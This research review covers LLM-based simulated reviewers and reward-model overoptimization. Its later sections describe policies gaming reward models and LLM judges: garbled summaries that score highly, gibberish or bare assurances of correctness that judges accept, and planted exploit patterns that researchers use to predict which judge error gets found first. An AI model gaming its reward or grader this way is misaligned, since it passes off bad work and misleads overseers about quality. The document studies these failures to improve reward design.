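On a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that answers 3 when the person answers 4 scores 0.75. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 3 would score 0.70 on average. The study therefore also reports correlations, which a constant guess cannot raise.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures two kinds of correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers. One shows, for a single question, whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. The other, the within-person correlation, shows whether a twin reproduces one person's pattern of high and low answers across questions. A simulated reviewer mainly needs a high within-person correlation, because training algorithms such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt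 with one another. Knowing that a reviewer is stricter than most would lower all the scores together and leave the policy's training unchanged.

### PersonaJudge

Survey answers are opinions about the world or oneself, whereas a reviewer judges particular outputs. To predict those judgments, He and colleagues built PersonaJudge, which puts a person's past verdicts in a language model's prompt, and they tested it on human reviewers.

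The reviewers in the study by He and colleagues were 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, helpfulness or both. Each of the two tasks had 21 annotators, who gave 100 verdicts apiece, for 4,200 in all. Three annotators judged each pair. The examples in the prompt came in four kinds: verdicts alone, verdicts with the screen log, verdicts with the commentary, and verdicts with both. Combining these with four numbers of examples and four language models gave 64 set-ups and 161,280 predictions.

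| Method of prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LLM judge with no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and screen log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and commentary | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, log and commentary | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Recommended single set-up | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Always the person's most common verdict | about 50% | about 47% |

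The rows for the four kinds of example are averages over models and numbers of examples. Commentary improved accuracy most, and the screen log usually lowered it. He and colleagues suggest that clicks and pauses are only indirectly connected to what the reviewer was thinking, while commentary states the reasons in words that a language model can use. Commentary also takes reviewers much longer, adding four and a half to five minutes to a verdict that took a little under a minute. Accuracy rose with the number of examples up to four and then stayed nearly flat.

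The recommended set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and commentary, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These headline gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had 64 set-ups to choose from. The average gain over all 64 was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 differences remained statistically significant on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

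Some of the improvement comes from knowing the particular person. He and colleagues checked this by scoring predictions the model made from someone else's examples. Predictions from the right person's examples were better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but with eight it was about 4 points.

But averaged over the set-ups, PersonaJudge did not reliably beat a baseline of always guessing the person's most common verdict. It was 1.9 points below that baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and the helpfulness gain could easily be chance. The recommended set-up was about 8 to 9 points above the baseline on both tasks, though again it was chosen from 64 set-ups.

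The "neutral" verdict explains much of this. The human reviewers chose it for 43.9% of pairs on harmlessness and 31.1% on helpfulness. The LLM judges chose it for at most 4% without examples and roughly 10% to 20% with them. The prompt may have contributed to the shortfall. The researchers balanced the examples between neutral verdicts and preferences as far as they could, so the prompt didn't show how often the person was neutral, which is the information the baseline uses.

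The effect of examples varied a lot between reviewers. For one reviewer on the harmlessness task, average accuracy rose from 12% without examples to 53% with them, most likely because this person was usually neutral and the judges almost never chose neutral without examples. For another reviewer, it fell from 51% to 44%. Averaged over all set-ups, accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness.

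Cases where a reviewer disagrees with the group matter most for simulating a particular expert. Reviewers departed from the majority verdict on 20% of the harmlessness pairs and 23% of the helpfulness pairs. PersonaJudge predicted the reviewer's verdict correctly in 36.7% and 36.0% of these cases, respectively, only slightly above the 33% that random guessing would score. Because a method that always predicts the majority would score zero on these cases, He and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model picked up something individual.

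The model also departed from the majority 12 to 15 points more often when the person did. This too is weaker evidence than it looks, because people disagree most about ambiguous pairs, and a model with no information about the person would probably also depart from the majority more often on those. The comparison with other people's examples is better evidence and suggests a real but small effect.

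The majority verdict matched individual reviewers 80% of the time on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, far above PersonaJudge. The comparison favors the majority verdict, because it includes the reviewer's own vote. At least two of the three reviewers always agree with the majority, so their average match rate can't fall below 67%.

The reviewers in the study didn't judge the same items twice, so we can't tell how close these accuracies are to the reviewers' own consistency. He and colleagues also used language models well behind those of late 2026, and only prompted them. Fine-tuning on a person's verdicts might work better. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. Fine-tuning on real replies raised the average log-probability that the model gave to the true reply from −3.56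 to −1.72. Rewarding the model with an LLM judge's scores instead lowered it to −4.4, even though the judge compared the model's replies with the true ones. This suggests that real data from the person matter more than a plausible idea of what people are like. But a model that predicts one expert would need far more verdicts than the 40 per person that PersonaJudge set aside for examples.

### Why the group is easier to predict

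Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 36 people to rate how well ten categories of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 rated the same 310 combinations without seeing any of the people's ratings. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average human rating. The researchers also correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and GPT-5's correlation was higher than those of 29 of the 36 people.

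That result is less impressive than it sounds, because it compares GPT-5 with one person at a time. The average of about two randomly chosen people predicted the rest of the group as well as GPT-5 did. Matching the group poorly also isn't an error, because on a matter of taste a person's own rating is the right answer for them.

A simple model shows how group and individual accuracy come apart. Treat each rating as a shared opinion plus a personal departure from it, where the departures are independent and equally large for everyone. If the ratings of any two people correlate at ρ, then

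correlation of the shared opinion with one person's ratings = √ρ

When ρ is 0.25, a model that predicts the shared opinion exactly correlates perfectly with the average of a very large group, but only at 0.5 with any one member. Averaging removes each member's personal departures from the shared opinion, which a simulation of one person has to get right.

Most published agreement figures for LLM judges describe groups. As *LLM-as-a-Demographic* notes, researchers usually validate a judge against a single target, such as a mean score or a majority label. Another test is whether the model could pass as one more member of the group. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and measured whether agreement within the group changed. The change was negligible for film ratings, but for labels on fact-checked political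 claims the study could not show that the model was equivalent to a person. A model can pass this test without predicting any particular person's verdicts, because it only has to disagree with people about as much as they disagree with one another.

### Scientific peer review

Peer review is a natural test of whether models can predict experts' verdicts. Conferences have published thousands of reviews with scores, and the reviewers read long technical documents rather than short chatbot answers. The test is difficult because reviewers agree so little with each other.

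In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to test how often they agreed. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed more often on rejections, since a paper that one committee rejected had only about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

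*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 between the overall scores that reviewers gave the same paper, in a sample of 984 computational linguistics submissions. It also cites correlations of 0.14 and 0.18 for another conference, and 0.55 for NeurIPS after correcting for differences in how reviewers use the scale. In the paper's own sample, agreement was higher on rejected papers (0.41) than on accepted ones (0.21), although few rejected papers had more than one review.

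For the review of grant proposals, Renganathan and colleagues put agreement at a kappa of about 0.17. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept half of all proposals, they agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%. A quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers.

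Some systems for simulating peer review look strong. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had a language model review 1,963 conference submissions in several roles, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour and an empiricist who looks for careful experiments. Another copy of the model then combined the reviews into a decision, which matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The best single role reached 71.9%.

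The sample contained 1,070 rejected papers, so always predicting rejection would have been right 54.5% of the time. The sample was probably also easier to predict than the real pool of submissions, because it included every paper that the conference had singled out for a talk or a spotlight. These made up two thirds of the accepted papers in the sample but only 16% of those at the conference. The human figure isn't an independent forecast, because the conference based its decisions partly on those same reviews.

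Most importantly, the simulated reviewers were used to predict the decision of a whole committee. Their agreement with individual human reviewers was much lower, with a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.2. Combining many simulated opinions helps to predict a decision that combines many human opinions, but it doesn't show a developer what one of those humans would say.

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *Generative Reviewer Agents*, tried to make each simulated reviewer realistic by giving it traits inferred from real reviews, such as strictness, openness to new ideas and interest in technical detail. They also let the model look up what reviewers had written about similar papers. On three sets of 1,000 papers, a version that applied a threshold to the simulated scores reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected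 ones, so always predicting rejection would give 0.50. Bougie and Watanabe compared all three results with the same human figure, 0.66, from the NeurIPS experiment.

These characters represent types of reviewer rather than individual people. Blind review hides who wrote each review, so Bougie and Watanabe had only one review per reviewer and estimated each reviewer's strictness by comparing that review with other people's. The largest public archive of expert verdicts therefore can't be used to test how well a model would predict one expert's verdicts after seeing fifty of that expert's reviews.

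Newer models are not much more accurate. Hatzel and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and four other models with five prompts. With its best prompt, GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.28 with human scores, close to the 0.31 between humans, but the average across all five prompts was 0.18. The method also favored the models, because when a paper had several human reviews, the researchers used the one closest to the model's score. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 typically missed the average human score by 0.71 points, which is worse than the 0.64 from always guessing 2.5.

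Prediction could be much better than 0.28, even though two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.31. Another reviewer is a poor predictor because that person adds their own quirks. Under a simple model in which each score combines a shared opinion with a personal departure from it, a perfect prediction of the shared opinion would correlate at √0.31, or about 0.56, with one reviewer's scores. Information about that particular reviewer could raise the correlation further.

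A model can also write better criticisms than human reviewers while failing to predict what a particular reviewer will say. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Yet an AI reviewer found only 27.1% of the problems that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as another human (25.8%). In a comparison of pairs, two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. Adding more AI reviewers to a panel would therefore add less variety than adding people, and would poorly imitate the disagreement among experts.

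### Who is hard to predict, and what the average leaves out

In the PersonaJudge experiment, He and colleagues found that people were harder to predict if they often chose "neutral" or often disagreed with the other reviewers. The correlation between a person's rate of neutral verdicts and the model's accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness, where neutral was the most common verdict. The correlation between disagreement and accuracy was −0.68 on helpfulness and −0.46 on harmlessness.

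Ten people did both tasks. Those who were often neutral on one tended to be often neutral on the other (a correlation of 0.73), but how easy a person was to predict on one task was only weakly correlated with how easy they were to predict on the other (0.18). Ten people are too few to be sure, but the result is a reason to test a simulated reviewer again whenever the task changes, even for the same person.

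This is a problem for the plan to extend one trusted expert's judgment to a million outputs. The expert is most valuable when they notice something other reviewers miss, but PersonaJudge did little better than random guessing when a reviewer disagreed with the consensus.

Average accuracy has a further limitation when another model will train on the predictions. It depends on how common each kind of output is in the test. If a rare kind makes up a share w of all outputs, then

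average accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy on the common kinds + w × accuracy on the rare kind

Suppose a simulated reviewer is right about 95% of ordinary outputs but always wrongly predicts approval for one kind of output that appears once in a thousand. This flaw lowers its average accuracy only from 95% to 94.9%, so it is hard to notice. He and colleagues held out 60 verdicts per person for testing, and a test of that size has a 94% chance of containing no such output.

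During training, a policy produces more of the outputs that the simulated reviewer rates highly, including those it overrates, so the mix of outputs moves away from the one in the test. If the rare kind grows from one output in a thousand to half of them, average accuracy falls to 47.5%, even though the simulated reviewer hasn't changed.

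## What happens when a model is trained against a simulated reviewer?

When a model is trained against a simulated reviewer, its outputs usually get better scores from both the simulated and the real reviewer at first. If training continues, the simulated reviewer's scores keep rising while the real reviewer's scores level off and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimization. How soon it happens depends on how developers built the simulated reviewer and whether they keep updating it.

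### Summaries that people stopped liking

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early measurement with real people. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted the reward model to data on which summary paid labelers chose in each of about 65,000 pairs.

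Moderate training against a simulated reviewer worked very well. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

To find how far this training could go before it stopped helping, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to their starting point and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

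One policy reached a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies the researchers finally used. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelled plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, unemployment and roommates followed nearly the same template. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about, but they were long, badly written and full of odd phrases that the reward model scored highly. The error was in the reward model's predictions, not the reviewers' judgment, since people disliked the summaries as soon as they saw them.

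The reward model was also less reliable on the outputs of a normally trained policy. The larger version agreed with a labeler on 69.7% of pairs written by the model that imitated human summaries, but only 62.3% of those written by the trained policy. Some of this drop probably came from harder comparisons, because labelers also agreed with one another less often, with agreement falling from 70.8% to about 60%.

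### A formula for the rise and fall

Having people score answers throughout optimization would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a gold judge, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had fitted to human preferences. The gold judge labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train simulated reviewers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against these reviewers and recorded the gold judge's scores throughout.

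Those scores followed two simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, then

gold score with best-of-n selection = d(a − b·d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d(a − b·log d)

The starting policy's score counts as zero. In both formulas, a larger a makes the score rise faster, and a larger b makes the curve bend down sooner. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method, and the values also depend on the simulated reviewer's size and the amount of data it learned from.

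Best-of-n selection is the easier case, because its divergence can be calculated from the number of answers alone:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is d − 0.25d², and its slope is 1 − 0.5d. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = 2. That corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
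|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing the best of 16 answers gives 90% of the largest possible gain. The gain would disappear at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

Under reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning changes a policy much more than the other method does, as measured by KL divergence, before the gold score peaks, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods. The two look more alike when one plots the gold score against the predicted score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

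Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers based both formulas on measured curves, not on a theory of how reward models fail.

The gold score peaked higher when the simulated reviewer was larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, simulated reviewers of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues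 warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the predictions can't explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the predicted score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with a predicted score one point higher then raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the predicted score.

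The gold score can fall only if its relationship to the simulated reviewer's score changes during training. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those in the simulated reviewer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the simulated reviewer may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

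Their setup leaves out reviewer error, which they call its main limitation. It treats the gold judge's preferences as the truth, but real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. The formulas therefore describe only how prediction error grows.

The gold judge and the simulated reviewers were also all built on GPT-3 models. They probably share more tendencies than a model and a person do, so overoptimization could begin sooner than these curves show if the gold judge were a person.

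A more recent law also includes the number of comparisons the simulated reviewer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and simulated reviewers of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

### One expert and a hundred thousand outputs

A developer who wants to extend one trusted expert's judgment has far fewer verdicts to work with. Ye and Benton ran the closest test of that plan so far, on two tasks:

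- Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert.

Ye and Benton call the simulated reviewer a proxy reward model, but I will call it the grader. In both tasks, it was built from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert whose verdicts it had to predict. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave the output a score out of 100.

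Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to measure how much improvement was possible. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They reported the other results as shares of these gains.

| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with rubrics based on the expert's gradings | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
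| Repeatedly fine-tuned on the expert's gradings | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The untuned grader's results correspond to about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans. Even these results depended on the expert, who graded a sample of outputs every 50 to 100 training steps. Ye and Benton stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall and used the previous version of the policy. Without those checks, a developer would see only the grader's scores, which kept rising.

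The rubric method worked in rounds. For stories, a strong model wrote 20 candidate rubrics from the expert's gradings, and Ye and Benton combined the three that agreed best with the expert. They trained the policy for 50 steps and had the expert grade about 100 new outputs. If the expert's average grade had clearly dropped, they wrote new rubrics. Otherwise, they continued training.

On stories, this took about 3,000 expert gradings, mostly to choose rubrics and check for overoptimization. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the untuned grader. Putting complete gradings into the prompt as examples mostly failed, although it recovered about 35% on stories when each story topic had its own examples.

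The fine-tuned grader learned from an initial batch of the expert's full gradings, then from a new batch every few hundred steps that covered the policy's latest writing. With 20,000 gradings in the initial batch and 10,000 in each later one, the method recovered the whole gain on stories. With 3,000 initially and 1,500 in each later batch, it recovered about 80% of the gain on stories and all of it on research plans.

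These are large savings over grading every output, but the smallest initial batch would still take one expert 500 hours if each careful grading took ten minutes. Smaller batches may not work, because fine-tuning the story grader on only a few gradings made it agree with the expert less than before.

Ye and Benton list using a model as the expert as one limitation of their study. A model can easily write a full explanation of every score, while a person would tire and might not be able to explain some of their preferences. In the research-planning task, the policy, the grader and the expert were all versions of Claude, so the expert was probably easier to predict than a human would be.

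Recovering 100% of the gain means the policy scored as well with the expert as it would have if trained directly on the expert's scores, so an exploit that worked on both the grader and the expert would count as progress. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results sometimes varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting values.

### Scores alone and written reasons

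One comparison in these experiments is especially relevant to ordinary reward models. Ye and Benton trained another story grader on as many expert gradings as the largest fine-tuned one, but removed the critiques, so it learned to predict only the expert's score.

When the grader learned from scores, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each new batch of scores brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps. The grader that learned from full critiques was updated every 800 steps, and the policy trained against it still recovered the whole gain.

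In another version, Ye and Benton trained the grader without the expert's scores. They gave it the expert's critique of a story, had it write its own grading using the critique, and then trained it to produce such gradings without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as training on the same number of complete gradings did. The critiques therefore seem to contain nearly all the information useful for training the grader.

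A likely reason is that a score alone has too many possible explanations. If a story gets 62, the cause could be its length, vocabulary, subject or ending, and a grader trained on limited data may rely on a feature that just happened to coincide with low scores. A critique of the ending rules out most of these explanations.

But the grader trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before scoring a new story, while the other gave a score immediately. So the comparison doesn't show whether the first grader benefited from learning the expert's reasons or from reasoning before each score.

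Two later studies suggest that reasoning before the verdict isn't enough. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which also used creative writing, compared judges that reason first with judges that give only an answer. The reasoning judges agreed more closely with the gold judge's labels on a fixed test, but training against the answer-only judges usually produced policies that the gold judge rated higher.

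In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, using LLM judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best policy came from a judge that gave its verdict before its critique. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it.

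Together, these results make it more likely that learning the expert's own reasons was what helped in Ye and Benton's experiment. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models, tasks and training methods.

### Why agreement predicts gains at first

Ye and Benton also tracked how well the grader agreed with the expert during training. They compared the two graders' advantages (scores relative to the average for the same prompt), so a difference in overall strictness didn't count as disagreement.

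A positive correlation between the two sets of advantages predicts that training will help. The expert's average score depends on how often the policy produces each possible output. A small training step makes outputs that the grader puts above average more common and the rest less common. If the expert also tends to put the first group above average, the expert's average score rises. Approximately,

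change in the expert's average = step size × average of (grader's advantage × expert's advantage)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four stories, which the expert scores at 70, 60, 50 and 40. The average is 55, so the expert's advantages are +15, +5, −5 and −15. The grader only distinguishes competent stories from clumsy ones, so its advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The product of the expert's and grader's advantages averages 10 across the four stories. With a step size of 0.1, the policy's chance of writing each of the first two stories rises from 25% to 27.5%, and its chance for each of the other two falls to 22.5%. The expert's average score rises from 55 to 56, as the formula predicts.

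The prediction holds only for a small step from the current policy. Suppose training continues until the policy writes only the first two stories, which the grader scores equally although the expert prefers one by ten points. Suppose also that some versions of these stories end with a philosophical musing, which raises the grader's score and lowers the expert's. The musing is the only remaining difference that the grader rewards, so further training makes it more common and the expert's scores fall. The grader hasn't changed, but the policy's stories no longer differ in ways that the grader and the expert agree on.

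Something like this happened in the experiments. Agreement fell as training went on, and it tended to fall faster for graders that were easier to overoptimize against. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive.

Ye and Benton also tested a more exact version of the estimate, based on the actual changes to the policy's parameters. It overwhelmingly predicted gains, even in periods when the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that a policy improves gradually but can get worse quickly, by becoming incoherent, inventing facts or writing at excessive length. In one run, the expert's scores dropped sharply around step 700 as the outputs grew much longer and began to switch between languages.

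An average over current outputs gives little warning of a failure that is still rare. The story policies also had no KL penalty to keep them near their starting point during training.

The correlation is still a useful check, because among graders made in similar ways, those that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. Measuring the agreement reliably took on the order of 1,000 expert gradings.

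### Refreshing the simulated reviewer

Since the simulated reviewer fails on kinds of output it wasn't trained on, an obvious response is to collect new human verdicts on what the policy now produces. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, training their final reward model partly on comparisons of summaries from policies trained against earlier reward models.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal stretches and train a new simulated reviewer before each one, the final gold score rises by

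b × d × log k

With the illustrative values a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, training against a single simulated reviewer would produce a gold score of about 4.2, and training against four in succession would produce about 7.7. This estimate assumes that each new simulated reviewer is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

Ye and Benton's results suggest that whether the first assumption holds depends on the method. After 350 steps of training on stories, they gave their prompted graders new feedback from the expert, but most of the updated graders still agreed with the expert less than the original graders had at the start. Choosing the outputs on which grader and expert disagreed most, instead of random ones, didn't help.

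Repeated fine-tuning worked better, and an additional experiment shows why. Ye and Benton trained a new policy with each of the story graders from successive rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the outputs of an untrained policy. After several hundred training steps, the graders from later rounds agreed with the expert more than the first-round grader did. Policies trained with the second- or third-round grader recovered the whole gain, unlike the policy trained with the first-round grader.

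The first grader was trained only on stories from an untrained policy. The later two were also trained on the expert's gradings of stories written after hundreds of training steps, and a new policy was likely to end up writing similar stories. All three graders would have performed about equally well in a test on the untrained policy's outputs. Refreshing the grader was less reliable for research plans, where overoptimization was more sudden and further rounds often failed to improve agreement.

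### Accuracy on a fixed test

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data, but flipped a different share of the labels at random for each. Each model then served as the gold judge, with the other nine as simulated reviewers, which made 90 pairs.

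More accurate simulated reviewers generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But simulated reviewers with similar accuracy could produce very different policies. Under heavy optimization, the scores hardly declined with one gold judge but declined for nearly every simulated reviewer with another. The researchers used random label errors to make their simulated reviewers less accurate, so the experiment may not show how well accuracy predicts results when the errors are systematic.

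How well accuracy predicted the result also depended on the test pairs. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most predictive when the gold judge ranked the better answer in each pair near the top and the worse one in the middle. For best-of-n selection, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers was more predictive. This makes sense because reinforcement learning moves the policy further toward highly rated answers, so mistakes about those answers matter more. A simulated reviewer that reliably tells bad answers from average ones can score well on the test but still be a poor guide for a policy that has stopped giving bad answers.

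A less accurate judge can give a more useful reward. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion as true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With the stronger of their two training judges, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. But training on ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

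Zhang and colleagues think this is because true-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total score. GRPO scores answers relative to each other, so the policies could not learn from tied answers which was better. The improvements were small, for example from 0.158 to 0.164 on a set of medical questions. With the weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

A judge's own training can also go on too long. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that versions of a judge saved partway through training sometimes provided better rewards than later versions.

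## Which of a simulated reviewer's errors does training find first?

A policy tends to exploit the error that earns it the most reward at the start of training first. Which error that is depends on how often the policy already produces each kind of bad output and how often the evaluator accepts it. An evaluator can have an obvious flaw that does no harm because the policy never produces the outputs that would trigger it.

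Most of the evidence comes from LLM judges that graded mathematics answers. These judges were not trained to predict a person's verdicts, but the problems had known answers, so researchers could directly count the wrong answers that the judges accepted.

### A flawed judge that caused no trouble

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems with the help of small LLM judges. One judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model. Another was the same model after fine-tuning to grade answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test.

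After about 450 training iterations, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge by submitting a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge marked as correct. The policy's reward rose sharply, while its accuracy eventually collapsed.

The policy never did this with the off-the-shelf judge, although that judge had similar flaws. In direct tests, it accepted answers made only of symbols 24% of the time (versus 30% for the fine-tuned judge) and gibberish 21% of the time (versus 11%). Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit these flaws.

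### Why an error must be both produced and accepted

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. If the policy never writes meaningless answers, the judge's tendency to accept them has no effect on training. If the policy does write them but the judge always rejects them, training makes them rarer.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

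exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that follow the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

This is the average number of rewards that a pattern would earn per step if the policy stayed as it was at the start. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and sometimes falls into one of two bad patterns:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2% | 0.5% |
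| Answers per step | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure (rewards per step) | 3.1 | 1.2 |

The policy should exploit pattern A first because, although the judge misses a larger share of pattern B, A earns rewards almost three times as fast. If a pattern began spreading quickly after 300 rewards, A would need about 96 steps to reach that point and B about 260. Both would probably need fewer in practice, since each reward makes the pattern more common.

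### Planting exploits in a policy

To test this prediction, Lyu and colleagues used 14 known patterns of empty or evasive answers, such as gibberish and bare assurances that the answer is correct. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, followed one of these patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers. Even if a judge had accepted all 14 patterns, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03.

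The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

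Before each training run, the researchers measured both rates and recorded the exposure of every pattern. They tested the judge on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from the policy. Then they trained the policy for 300 steps with GRPO, using only the judge's verdicts as the reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

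The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in all. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. The first pattern exploited had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these 12 runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5, it ranked highest on neither measure.

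These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are less independent than they seem. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each from a separate starting policy with only two planted patterns. They chose pairs of patterns for which the prediction from exposure differed from one of the two simpler predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

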